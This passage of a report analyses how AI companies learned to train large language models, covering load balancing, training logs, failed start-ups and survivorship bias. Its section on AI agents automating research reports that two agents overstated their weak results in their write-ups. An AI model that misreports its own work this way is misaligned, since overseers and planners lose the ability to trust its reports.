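Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens that went to expert *i*, and *n̄* is the average. The correction steers tokens away from experts that got too many and toward those that got too few. But it is the same size whether an expert is 1 percent or 50 percent off, so the biases never quite settle. After unstable early runs of Trinity Large, Arcee replaced the sign with tanh(2(*n̄* − *n*ᵢ)/*n̄*), which shrinks as the error shrinks. An expert with 10 percent too few tokens then gets about a fifth of the full correction. Arcee also smoothed the corrections over time.

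Microsoft found instead that the choice of balancing method mattered much less than counting the tokens across all the GPUs at once. It also compared its own layout, which alternates layers with and without experts, with one like DeepSeek's, which has experts in every layer and one shared expert. With the same amount of computation, the two performed about equally well, but Microsoft's layout took 18 percent less training time to reach the same loss on its hardware. Even when a paper describes a design exactly, readers still have to find out whether it suits their own machines.

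Published software can have even more influence than a paper. In 2025, DeepSeek released DeepEP, a program for moving data between experts. Microsoft, which had more money and chips than almost anyone, changed its own model to use DeepEP. It reduced one of the model's internal dimensions from 3,328 to 3,072 because the program required a multiple of 512.

In two years DeepSeek went from following Llama's architecture to being the source new developers relied on most. More of the ideas in the table come from DeepSeek than from any other developer. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the chip maker AMD, cites the reports on V2, V3 and V4. DeepSeek also learned from its readers. Several settings for V4 came from work on Muon by Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 had started from V3. In the final stage of V4's post-training, one model learns from several specialist models that DeepSeek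 had trained, and DeepSeek credits Thinking Machines among the sources of this method.

Developers have usually begun to replace a design by the time they publish it. Thinking Machines released Inkling 19 months after the V3 report. By then DeepSeek had published V4, which has a new form of attention and no longer has dense first layers. Inkling still has two, but Thinking Machines started pretraining it several months before V4 came out and could not have known about these changes. Papers can therefore help a new developer reach the level of the previous generation, but to catch up it needs to improve on the published designs.

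### What a list of references leaves out

References are a poor record of how a company learned something. Arcee credits query-key normalisation to a 2020 paper, while Microsoft credits two papers from 2023. Either company may have first seen it in someone else's code. References also don't show what a company learned from people it hired. Jeremy Bernstein, who co-wrote the original Muon post, was working at Thinking Machines by September 2025, so Inkling's developers could ask him about Muon as well as read the post.

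Most reports also leave out what a team tried and dropped. Arcee, a partial exception, reported testing a published tokenization method called SuperBPE, which can treat several words as one token. The method cut the number of tokens by about 29 percent for English text, but Arcee could not reproduce the improvement in model quality at the size of its experiments, so it dropped the method. Readers can then skip the test, or at least know that the improvement is not guaranteed. Thinking Machines, by contrast, published no experiments on its own changes to the usual recipe.

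Even the developers may not know which of their choices matter. DeepSeek says it kept many components and tricks in V4 to reduce risk, which made the design fairly complicated, and that it plans to find out which are essential. Until then, anyone who copies the whole design may copy unnecessary parts too. DeepSeek also does not fully understand why two of its methods for keeping training stable work.

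Released code fills some of these gaps. DeepSeek leaves minor details of V4's attention out of the report and refers readers to its code for an unambiguous version. Raschka also learned from released code that Inkling's global attention layers have explicit information about relative position only for the last 1,024 tokens.

Training data remains the largest omission. The report on V4 gives Muon's coefficients to four decimal places, but says only that the training text includes mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other high-quality material, without giving proportions. DeepSeek's model card for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) adds only that the data came from the public internet and licensed sources. Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling covers training data in two short paragraphs. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's separate document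 on the subject.

Microsoft describes its data sources and how it chose the mixture at much greater length, and the Allen Institute publishes its data in full. So a new developer can find a usable data recipe, but not those used for the strongest models. Even a published recipe may not suit another model, as Hugging Face found when it used too much code. This may be why Arcee went to a specialist for data but took its architecture mostly from papers.

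Conversation leaves the least record of how methods spread. Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, asked Shawn Wang, a host of Latent Space, how unpublished methods get out of leading laboratories. Wang cited "just San Francisco parties", where people who have studied or worked together talk, and the movement of staff between companies. He said that people sometimes rename an idea they have heard about and publish it as their own, and gave the South Korean company Upstage AI as an example. When this happens, the paper that others later cite is not the origin of the idea.

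Wang and his co-host had also helped spread one such secret. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on their podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI had not disclosed. DeepSeek published its first mixture-of-experts design about half a year later. Google had described the general approach years before, so DeepSeek may not have needed the hint. But researchers in Hangzhou could hear the rumour as easily as those in San Francisco, and the idea that the strongest model in the world worked this way would have made the approach seem much less risky.

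## What companies still had to learn by running

Developers can now take much of a new model's design from papers, but those who did so still ran into problems during training. Some kept logs or described the problems in technical reports, which makes it possible to check whether a paper available at the time would have prevented each one.

### The OPT-175B logbook

When Meta released OPT-175B, its 2022 attempt to match GPT-3, it also published a 114-page logbook by the engineers who had kept the training run going. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that they largely copied GPT-3's model sizes and settings, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run.

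Hardware failed throughout the two months. At least 35 times, the engineers had to pause the run, test the machines, remove the faulty ones and resume from the last saved copy of the model. They estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. They swapped out more than 100 machines, in a cluster that needed only 124 at a time. Glenn Lockwood's page *OPT-175B* estimates that the cluster did useful work for only 52 to 59 percent of the run.

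The loss also diverged repeatedly, shooting up instead of falling. The GPUs stored most of the model's numbers in a 16-bit format, in which very small values round to zero. To prevent this, the training program multiplies the loss by a scale factor, which it lowers whenever a value becomes too large to store. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the scale factor collapsed towards zero and the values in the network's last layer spiked. They learned to restart with a lower learning rate from a copy saved before the collapse, choosing one after which the last layer's values had tended to fall. These restarts therefore partly determined the learning rate they ended up with.

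They tried other changes during the run. Limiting the size of each update more tightly helped early on. They also switched to a simpler update rule, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scale factor sometimes rescued the run, but not always. Installing a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software made the run faster and reduced the growth in the last layer.

*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes how the team watched the curves for much of the day and decided on the spot when to pause, lower the learning rate or replace a machine. The notes also describe early tuning runs that the team wasted because of a bug in the code that split the model across GPUs. About four years later, Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens of training to a bug in the same kind of code.

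Reading could have prevented some of this. The A100 also supported bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values and makes the scale factor unnecessary. Google had used it on its own chips for years, and Microsoft AI now uses it by default. Bfloat16 might not have stopped the growth in the last layer, though. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed the settings of a successful run but didn't explain what had gone wrong, so Meta's engineers had to work out for themselves which signals came before a collapse.

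Other developers had similar trouble at about the same time. A June 2026 talk published on sam.onl lists frequent loss spikes in the training of BLOOM and increasingly frequent ones in GLM-130B. It also reports that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 had 419 failures in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Software recovered from 99 percent of them without help, whereas engineers had handled about a third of the restarts on OPT-175B by hand.

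For every thousand GPUs, OPT-175B's training run restarted about 1.7 times a day, and Llama 3's failed about 0.5 times a day. The chips were different, and a restart is not quite the same as a failure, so Meta's experience accounts for only part of the improvement. Meta's system for recovering automatically from failures is clearer evidence of learning, because Meta had to build it.

### Reka and the rented cluster

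Yi Tay, a researcher who left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, described its first year in a 2024 blog post. He was most surprised by how much rented clusters varied. Some had only minor faults, while others failed every few hours and were unusable. At Google, he had once forgotten to stop a job training a model with 20 billion parameters, and it ran for a month without failing. Reka also had to work without Google's internal software and build on open code that he thought was worse.

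His judgement about models seems to have transferred much better. Reka could not afford to test its settings on a long series of progressively larger models, so it ran a few short tests, changed many settings at once and relied on instinct for the rest. It still produced strong models with 7 and 21 billion parameters. Although this is a founder's account of his own company, it suggests that experienced hires bring a sense of which settings will work, but not knowledge of a cluster that nobody on the team has used before.

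### Arcee's new chips and its small models

Arcee had a newer version of the same problem because its 400-billion-parameter model, Trinity Large, was among the first large models trained on Nvidia's B300 chips. Sirovatka and colleagues report recurring GPU faults that gradually subsided as the team installed new firmware. Early test versions of PyTorch, the software used for training, did not fully support the chips, and later versions ran more slowly on them. The team found a version that worked well by repeatedly halving the range of versions left to test. They could not have looked it up in a paper, because hardly anyone had used the chips at that scale.

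The two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, were meant to catch problems in the data, design and software before the large run. They trained without loss spikes. But the first runs of Trinity Large were unstable, and the team suspected the rule it had borrowed from DeepSeek for balancing load across experts.

That rule changes every expert's bias by a fixed amount, *γ*, so the combined size of the change in a layer with *N* experts is about *γ*√*N*. Trinity Large has 256 experts a layer, compared with 128 in Nano and Mini, so its change is about 1.4 times as large. The team first tried corrections proportional to the imbalance, with no upper limit. These balanced the experts quickly but made training unstable later, so the smoother rule it adopted also has a cap.

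The finished run had no loss spikes. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the new rule was one of several measures, and Trinity Large also differed from the smaller models in other ways, such as using four experts per token instead of eight. DeepSeek-V3 and Inkling both have 256 experts per layer and use the fixed-step rule, so the number of experts cannot be the whole cause. Arcee could have learned the fixed-step rule from DeepSeek's papers, but neither those papers nor its own smaller models gave it a reason to distrust the rule.

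Arcee made another repair while Trinity Large was training. Its software fed each long document to the model in consecutive pieces, so a few documents could dominate several batches in a row. The team built a buffer that holds thousands of documents and draws pieces from them at random. In a small test, this cut the unevenness between parts of a batch by 46 percent. Without the buffer, the team would have had to double the batch size to get equally steady training. Based on these results, the team added the buffer to the live run after about 14.5 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens. The unevenness fell more than fourfold, though some of that drop may be due to a change in the data mixture at the same point.

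The method of feeding documents that caused the trouble is standard and used in open frameworks such as TorchTitan, which Arcee had built on. A developer that borrows software can therefore inherit its weaknesses, and may not notice them until it trains a large model.

Some of what Arcee learned had already been published. When the team trained Nano on texts of 128,000 tokens, the length it had to handle, it scored 0.38 on a test of finding facts in long documents. Training on texts twice as long raised the score to 0.55, which the team could have expected from two earlier papers. Better data and settings then raised it to 0.86. Mini reached 0.89 without the longer texts, so in this case a larger model made the problem easier.

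### Microsoft's ladder and the tests that misled it

Microsoft AI tested far more before its main run. Its ladder has eight model sizes, from 3.9 billion parameters (365 million active) to about a trillion (36 billion active). The number of layers determines nearly everything else about a model, including its width, so researchers can compare two designs at any size without choosing the details again.

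Microsoft compares them using the scaling-law method described earlier for Meta's Muse Spark, and repeats the calculation at several sizes. Using more experts passed this test, for example. At the largest size tested, a model with 256 experts per layer would have needed about 19 percent more compute than one with 512 to reach the same loss, a gain of about 1.19. The gain for 1,024 experts was about 1.35. Microsoft chose 512 as a compromise between quality and the cost of training and running the model.

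When Microsoft's researchers compared two data mixtures, the result from a smaller model did not hold in a larger one. About half the text in one mixture was code, while the other had much more science and mathematics. In a model with 5 billion active parameters, the science mixture did better on a held-out science test. The researchers then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led for about the first half of training, but the code mixture finished ahead on the science test.

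The researchers traced this to two sources of science text that were high in quality but repetitive. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the science mixture and 0.3 percent of the other mixture. A small model can still learn from such text, while a larger one seems to run out of things to learn from it. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, each of the two runs took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

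Published work disagreed on this point. Some methods assume that the better of two mixtures at a small scale will also be better at a large one, but other work had found that the value of a source depends on the size of the model. A careful reader would have known there was a risk but not whether it applied to these two sources. Microsoft then trained several thousand small models on different mixtures, limited how often any source could repeat, and tested the most promising mixtures at a larger scale. After that, the best mixture no longer changed with model size.

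Microsoft's final data mixture was 55 percent code, more than five times the share that Hugging Face chose for SmolLM3. Microsoft gives coding half the weight in the score it uses to judge mixtures, so each choice may be right for its purpose.

### Five generations and a rehearsal

Microsoft rebuilt its design several times before the final run. Early versions set a fixed limit on how many tokens each expert could take in one step and dropped any extra. This made the traffic between GPUs predictable, but Microsoft found that the limit could change which balancing method came out best in its experiments, even when very few tokens were dropped. It switched to a design that drops none, so the amount of data sent to each expert varies from step to step. The GPUs then had to exchange the sizes of these transfers in advance, which slowed training until engineers overlapped this exchange with other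 work.

The table shows the results of such changes. Chip use is the share of the GPUs' theoretical peak speed that went into useful calculation, before and after engineers tuned the software for the new design. The last column is the efficiency gain over version 2.

| Version | Main change | Active parameters | Chip use before tuning | Chip use after tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First on Nvidia's GB200 chips | 23 billion | 18% | 22% | 1.00 |
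| 3 | Drops no tokens | 23 billion | 22% | 22% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 512 experts instead of 192, twice as many GPUs | 23 billion | 16% | 20% | 1.69 |
| 5 | Larger model | 35 billion | 18% | 20% | 1.69 |

Progress per GPU-hour, calculated by multiplying chip use by the gain, rose by about half between versions 2 and 5. All of the increase came from better designs, while engineers made more than twenty software improvements just to keep chip use at about a fifth of the peak. Other changes to the recipe also contributed to the gains, so the column does not isolate the effect of each listed change.

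Microsoft also trained an earlier model, with 23 billion active parameters, on the full 30 trillion tokens, which took about 4.1 × 10^24 operations. One of the two mixture runs may have been the first part of this run, since the models were the same size. Even if it was, the earlier runs of this size took at least 6.9 × 10^24 operations in total, about as many as the final model. Cottier assumed that a leading laboratory's total compute would be twice that of its final run. Microsoft used about twice as much even without counting its thousands of small models.

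The final pretraining run was uneventful. The loss spiked several times early on but recovered each time, and nobody changed the settings during the run. The run reached 90 percent of its ideal speed on about 8,000 GPUs, losing 51 hours over what must have been about three weeks. Slower calculation accounted for 18 of those hours, pauses for 14, and repeating lost steps for 6.5. OPT-175B's cluster was an eighth of the size and did useful work for little more than half the time.

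Microsoft AI still needed these rehearsals, even though its leaders had trained large models at Inflection and it had hired from Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that a company learns things through trial and error that it cannot get by hiring, at least when it builds its own software and data from scratch.

### Thinking Machines' second recipe

Thinking Machines Lab improved a great deal between Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models it announced on the same day. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and both figures are less than a third of Inkling's. The company attributes the smaller model's strength to improvements in the pretraining data and recipe, since both models went through the same post-training.

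| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small (preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.7% | 29.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 52.7% |
| Tau 3 Banking (customer service with tools) | 23.7% | 13.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 20.9% |

Inkling-Small and Inkling get almost the same results on reasoning, but Inkling-Small stores far fewer facts and does worse on some long tasks. A model with fewer parameters has less room for facts, and a better training recipe can make up for only part of that. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, Artificial Analysis gave the released version of Inkling-Small 40 points on its index, one fewer than Inkling.

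If Thinking Machines trained Inkling-Small on as many tokens as Inkling, it used less than a third of the compute. This is a guess, because the company has not published the token counts. A threefold saving would be roughly a year of shared progress by the MIT estimate, but Thinking Machines achieved it within months of starting to pretrain Inkling. Some of its staff had worked on GPT-4o, and they evidently still learned a lot from their first large run at the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the better recipe had already been published, because the company has not said what it changed.

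### Which problems reading could have prevented

Microsoft's clearest examples of avoidable trouble came in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts by choosing among likely next tokens and ignoring the unlikely ones. If the training step then includes the ignored tokens, the run can collapse within a few steps. DeepSeek had published the remedy, which is to leave those tokens out of training too, and Microsoft adopted it. The size of updates also jumped suddenly when the model's probabilities had changed too much since it generated an attempt. Microsoft capped that change, a remedy that resembles one other researchers had published in 2020.

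Another kind of collapse came from Microsoft's own software. One program generated the attempts and another trained on them, and tiny differences in their arithmetic built up until the run diverged. Going back to an earlier copy of the model often did not help, because the parameters had been damaged many steps before the problem became visible. Microsoft collected about a million of the model's successful attempts, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them, and resumed from there.

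The table sorts the main problems by how much a paper or other published source could have helped.

| Developer | Problem | What was already public | Avoidable by reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Collapse caused by ignored tokens | DeepSeek's remedy | Yes |
| Microsoft | Jumps in the size of updates | A similar cap from 2020 | Yes |
| Arcee | Weak results on long texts | Advice to train on longer ones | Yes |
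| Meta | Diverging loss | GPT-3's settings, and a safer number format | In part |
| Arcee | Unstable balancing of experts | The rule itself, and alternatives to it | In part |
| Arcee | Long documents bunched together | The borrowed software, with the weakness in it | In part |
| Microsoft | Best data mixture changing with size | Conflicting findings | In part |
| Meta, Arcee, Reka | Failing or unfamiliar machines | Little about those particular machines | No |
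| Microsoft | Mismatch between its two programs | General remedies | Mostly not |

The avoidable problems cost fairly little because they showed up quickly or in small models, while the partly avoidable ones cost much more because they appeared only in large runs. For the latter, published work described a method that had succeeded elsewhere, and the developer had to find out whether it would work at a new size or with different data. A colleague who had seen it fail could have saved some of that expense. Tay found that even such a colleague is of limited use with unfamiliar machines, and a company does better to rent from someone who already runs the cluster well. Arcee, for example, trained on clusters that Prime Intellect managed.

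Records of this kind exaggerate the importance of trial and error, because a team that reads about a fault and avoids it has nothing to log. Arcee, for example, adopted query-key normalisation because others had warned of growing attention scores, and its report describes no problems with them. On the other hand, companies have reasons to leave out embarrassing mistakes, and Meta is unusual in having published its log.

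### AI agents with the papers but no colleagues

AI agents are in some ways the purest case of learning from publications, because they have read much of what researchers have written about training but have no memory of earlier laboratory runs and nobody to ask. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, tested whether such agents could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers.

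Two of the models had not been exposed to the human method. After each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

The newer models' result resembles Arcee's and Microsoft's experience that knowing a method did not guarantee its full benefit. But it doesn't show what the agents lacked. They may have needed details that the method's inventors never wrote down, or just more experiments. Microsoft trained several thousand small models just to settle its data mixture, on a far larger budget than the one in this test. The test also covers only one task, and it doesn't separate the effect of the newer models' knowledge of the method from that of their greater general ability.

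GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups. A developer that learns from its own runs needs an honest record of what failed, and Hugging Face found its bug only because the team did not trust a loss curve that looked fine. An agent that reports a weak result as a strong one would mislead whoever plans the next run.

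## Well-funded companies that fell short

Companies that publish accounts of their training problems have mostly solved them. Others with money and talented staff released a modest model late, gave up training their largest models, or switched to another developer's models, and few explained why in detail. A company may fall short because it lacks know-how, but also because it lacks compute, money, customers or a settled plan.

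### Reflection AI before Beam

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind to found Reflection AI in early 2024. At DeepMind they had worked on Gemini and the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, according to Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. They spent the company's first year building coding agents. Its agent Asimov ran on other developers' models, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service.

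Reflection changed course in October 2025, when it raised $2 billion, including about $800 million from Nvidia. Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI* reported that the company would train an open-weight frontier model on tens of trillions of tokens and release it in 2026. The original target for the release was early 2026. The table is based on FutureSearch's history of the company.

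| Date | Money and compute | Staff and products |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million raised | Public launch |
| October 2025 | $2 billion raised at an $8 billion valuation | About 60 staff |
| March 2026 | About $2.5 billion raised at $25 billion | – |
| June 2026 | Rented chips come online at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site, for about $150 million a month | – |
| July 2026 | $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius | About 230 staff |
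| October 2026 | Reported talks with Nvidia about a sale | Beam previewed on the 5th, weights released on the 16th |

Reflection seems to have been waiting for chips, since it showed Beam about four months after the Colossus 2 chips came online. But the company had said in October 2025 that it already had a cluster, so a shortage of chips may not be the whole explanation. It was also still hiring most of the people it needed. Reflection released a model 12 months after it changed course, compared with nine months for Meta and 17 for Thinking Machines. Releasing a first model in early 2026 would have been exceptionally fast, so Reflection missed its target partly because the target was unrealistic.

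### What Reflection did in its first large run

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) puts pretraining at "under four weeks", or 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Reinforcement learning took another four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) puts all of training at two months.

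Reflection pretrained its model on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly as many as DeepSeek used for V3 nearly two years earlier. Reinforcement learning took about 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, over three times as many as Inkling.

The two runs were a small part of Reflection's spending. Together they used about 10.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $50 million at an assumed $5 an hour. That is a third of one month's rent at Colossus 2. Reflection probably spent much of the rest on experiments and on the larger model it was already training when it published its report, but it has not given a breakdown.

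Reflection took much of its design from others. It used DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts layout without the shared experts, Google's ratio of five local attention layers to one global, and Nvidia's Megatron software as the starting point for its own training program. It also borrowed DeepSeek's fixed-step rule for balancing the load on experts and, like Arcee, had to change it. Reflection found that routing could become unstable late in large runs, and suspected that a fixed correction was too large once the routing had settled. It made the correction shrink over time:

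*γ*(*t*) = ½ *γ*₀ [1 + cos(π (*t* − *T*₀) / (*T* − *T*₀))]

Here *t* is the current step, *T* is the last step, and *T*₀ is the end of a short warm-up during which the correction stays at *γ*₀. The correction falls to half its original size halfway through the rest of the run and to zero at the end. By then Beam's busiest expert was handling only 4 percent more tokens than it would under an even split.

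Reflection also avoided the problem with repeated data that had made Microsoft's small tests misleading. Beam was trained on its 13.7 trillion distinct tokens about 1.7 times on average, while a small test model, trained on far less text, would repeat almost none of its data. Reflection scaled down the data available to each small model in proportion to the length of its training, so that every model on the scaling ladder repeated its data as often as Beam would. Reflection cites Microsoft's report but credits the idea to earlier academic work.

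The finished run reached 21 percent of its chips' theoretical peak speed, about the same as Microsoft's run. So Reflection does not seem to have lacked pretraining know-how. Its contributors include Aakanksha Chowdhery and Romal Thoppilan, who are listed first on Google's papers on PaLM and LaMDA, two of its early large language models.

### How Beam compared with other open models

The table gives results that Reflection published. Most of the figures for other models come from their developers or from outside testers.

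| | Beam | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 41 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 104 billion | 16 billion |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1% | 63.8% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 43.3% | – | 44.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.0% | 29.7% | 40.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
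| GPQA Diamond | 90.6% | 87.2% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 16.3% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 23.4% | 14.3% |

Reflection calls Beam competitive with GLM-5.2. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release in December 2025. By that comparison, Beam was about ten months behind the frontier, much like Thinking Machines' first model.

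Beam did less well in independent evaluations. According to FutureSearch, it scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index at release, tenth among open-weight models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led with 46. After Artificial Analysis revised the index to rely more on private tests, FutureSearch put Beam at about 17.7, against 46.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 30.6 for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. Artificial Analysis gives a score of 20 to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with only 27 billion total parameters.

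Reflection designed Beam to be cheap to run, which explains some of the gap. Its reinforcement learning penalised unnecessary tokens. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou says that applying such a penalty naively teaches a model not to solve the task. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has fewer active parameters and beats Beam on every test in the table except CritPt. Marshall also points out that DeepSeek is missing from Reflection's chart comparing models' scores with their token use. The design goal therefore can't explain the whole gap. Beam was also Reflection's first mixture of experts, while DeepSeek had been training them for more than two years.

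A shortage of money could still end Reflection's attempt. The company had agreements with several US government agencies when it unveiled Beam (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026), but FutureSearch's median forecast for its annual revenue rate at the end of 2027 is $60 million. Its rent at Colossus 2 alone is $1.8 billion a year. In October, the Financial Times reported that talks with Nvidia about further investment or a purchase were at an early stage (Reuters, *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it*, 2026). One option was an "acqui-hire", which Constantin describes as a way for Nvidia to take the staff and technology without a lengthy review (*Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, 2026).

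### Three start-ups that stopped

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and within eight months investors valued it at more than $1 billion. Its first open model, Yi-34B, used the architecture of Meta's Llama. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning ranked sixth on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, above the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released five months earlier. Lee said the company had trained it for $3 million on 2,000 H100s in about a month, which is about half the GPU time that DeepSeek reported for V3 two months later.

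Lee announced in January 2025 that 01.AI would stop training its largest models. He told Chinese reporters that only big technology companies could afford to continue, and that a start-up should concentrate on smaller, cheaper models that customers would pay for. 01.AI set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud division, and Chinese media reported that much of 01.AI's pretraining team moved to Alibaba. Two months later, 01.AI was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

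Lee had a reason to blame money rather than his team, but the results support him. In the MIT regression by Mertens and colleagues, 01.AI had the third-largest company effect across all models. Among large models, it ranked ahead of Meta and Alibaba, which took on 01.AI's staff. DeepSeek had similar chips and a similar start date, but its owner paid for its research and did not need customers.

Aleph Alpha, a German company founded in 2019, was training language models before ChatGPT existed. In November 2023 it announced that it had raised more than $500 million, though German newspapers later reported that only about €110 million of this was equity. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. The company moved to software that helps governments and businesses use AI models, including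 other developers' models. By then it had also fallen far behind in scale, and its latest model had only 7 billion parameters. Unlike 01.AI, it has no late result that shows how well its team could train a large model.

Adept had better-known founders than either. David Luan had been vice president of engineering at OpenAI and had led work on large models at Google. His co-founders Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had co-written the transformer paper, but they soon left to start Essential AI. Adept raised $350 million in March 2023 to build agents that operate software, and released two open models of about 8 billion parameters that year. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and many of his colleagues and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that building both its own general models and a product would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money.

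### Apple

In June 2024 Apple announced AI features that would run on its own models, one of about 3 billion parameters for phones and a larger one for its servers, with some requests going to ChatGPT. In March 2025 it postponed the most ambitious feature, a version of its assistant Siri that could use personal information and act inside apps.

In Apple's own comparison from June 2025, its server model did better than Llama 4 Scout, a model of similar size, but worse than GPT-4o, which was already a year old. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable of the options it had evaluated. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year.

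Explanations for Apple's shortfall differ. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the first design for the new Siri worked but could not be made reliable enough, so the team started over with a second design. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Apple's finance chief had cut back the AI group's chip request in 2023, leaving the group to look for computing power at Google and Amazon. Yet Apple had trained its 2024 server model on 8,192 of Google's chips, which was enough for a serious attempt.

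Apple had also hired experienced people. John Giannandrea, who ran its AI work from 2018, had been head of search and AI at Google, and Ruoming Pang, who led the team that trained its models, had worked at Google for about 15 years. Pang left for Meta in July 2025, and several colleagues followed. By then Bloomberg had reported that Apple was considering outside models for Siri, so staff had reason to doubt that the company would back their work. Apple can sell phones without having the best model, and like Microsoft, it could use another company's.

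### What each company lacked

| Company | Experienced people | What it gave up or missed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | DeepMind founders, then senior authors of Google's models | Early-2026 release, leading open model | A late change of direction, then a wait for chips |
| 01.AI | A team that had come close to the frontier | Training its largest models | Money |
| Aleph Alpha | Staff with several years of its own training runs | Competing on general models | Customers, with compute a likely second |
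| Adept | Founders from OpenAI and Google | Independence and its own large models | Money, split between models and a product |
| Apple | Leaders from Google | Relying on its own models | Direction, with know-how a possible second |

None of the five is a clear case of a company that had enough money and chips but failed because it didn't know how to train a model. Apple comes closest, but it had other ways to serve its customers and may have stopped before its team could improve. Meta is a better example of a well-funded company falling short, since it had the chips, the motive and three earlier generations of models, and still produced a weak one in Llama 4.

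A weak model also makes it harder for a company to raise money, so an executive can truthfully blame money for a problem that began with a lack of know-how. 01.AI's case is therefore the most convincing of the three start-ups', because outsiders had tested its model shortly before the company stopped.

### Is hiring experienced people enough?

Hiring people who had worked on leading models was not enough for Adept, Apple and Reflection, none of which produced a model near the frontier. Anthropic and xAI also had experienced staff, but they had investors or an owner willing to pay for many training runs, and they made training large models their main business from the start.

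A weaker version of the claim holds up better. Reflection's founders were best known for reinforcement learning, but by hiring people with the skills they lacked, the company went from having no pretrained model to a respectable one in a year, and its first large run went smoothly. The gap between Beam and DeepSeek's best small model gives a rough idea of what recruits don't bring with them, though DeepSeek may also have better data.

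These failures do not show that know-how cannot be bought. The evidence for that would be a company that hired veterans, gave them chips, a clear goal and several attempts, and still got poor models. No such case is well documented. In two of the five cases, a larger company (Amazon in one, Alibaba in the other) took on much of the team that the start-up could no longer support, evidently expecting the team's skills to carry over. Nvidia was considering the same for Reflection. Microsoft's long wait after hiring Inflection's staff suggests that such expectations can be wrong, but Microsoft also had little need to hurry.

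### How many attempts go uncounted

Of the seven companies with the most complete records of founding dates and first models, five (Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot) came within six months of the frontier. Thinking Machines and Reflection did not. This sample may suffer from survivorship bias, since it could leave out companies that failed before they were noticed, and a reader could wrongly conclude from it that about 70 percent of well-funded entrants succeed.

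Most companies on the list became known because they succeeded. Ten other start-ups trained large models or set out to: 01.AI, Adept, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Baichuan, Character.AI, Essential AI, Inflection, Reka and Stability AI. Only 01.AI has a good claim to have come as close, based on users' votes. Adding all ten lowers the rate to five in 17, or about 30 percent. The larger list still omits companies that failed before releasing anything.

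A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. If a share *p* of attempts succeed and everyone hears of them, but people hear of only a share *v* of the failures, the success rate they see is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *v*)

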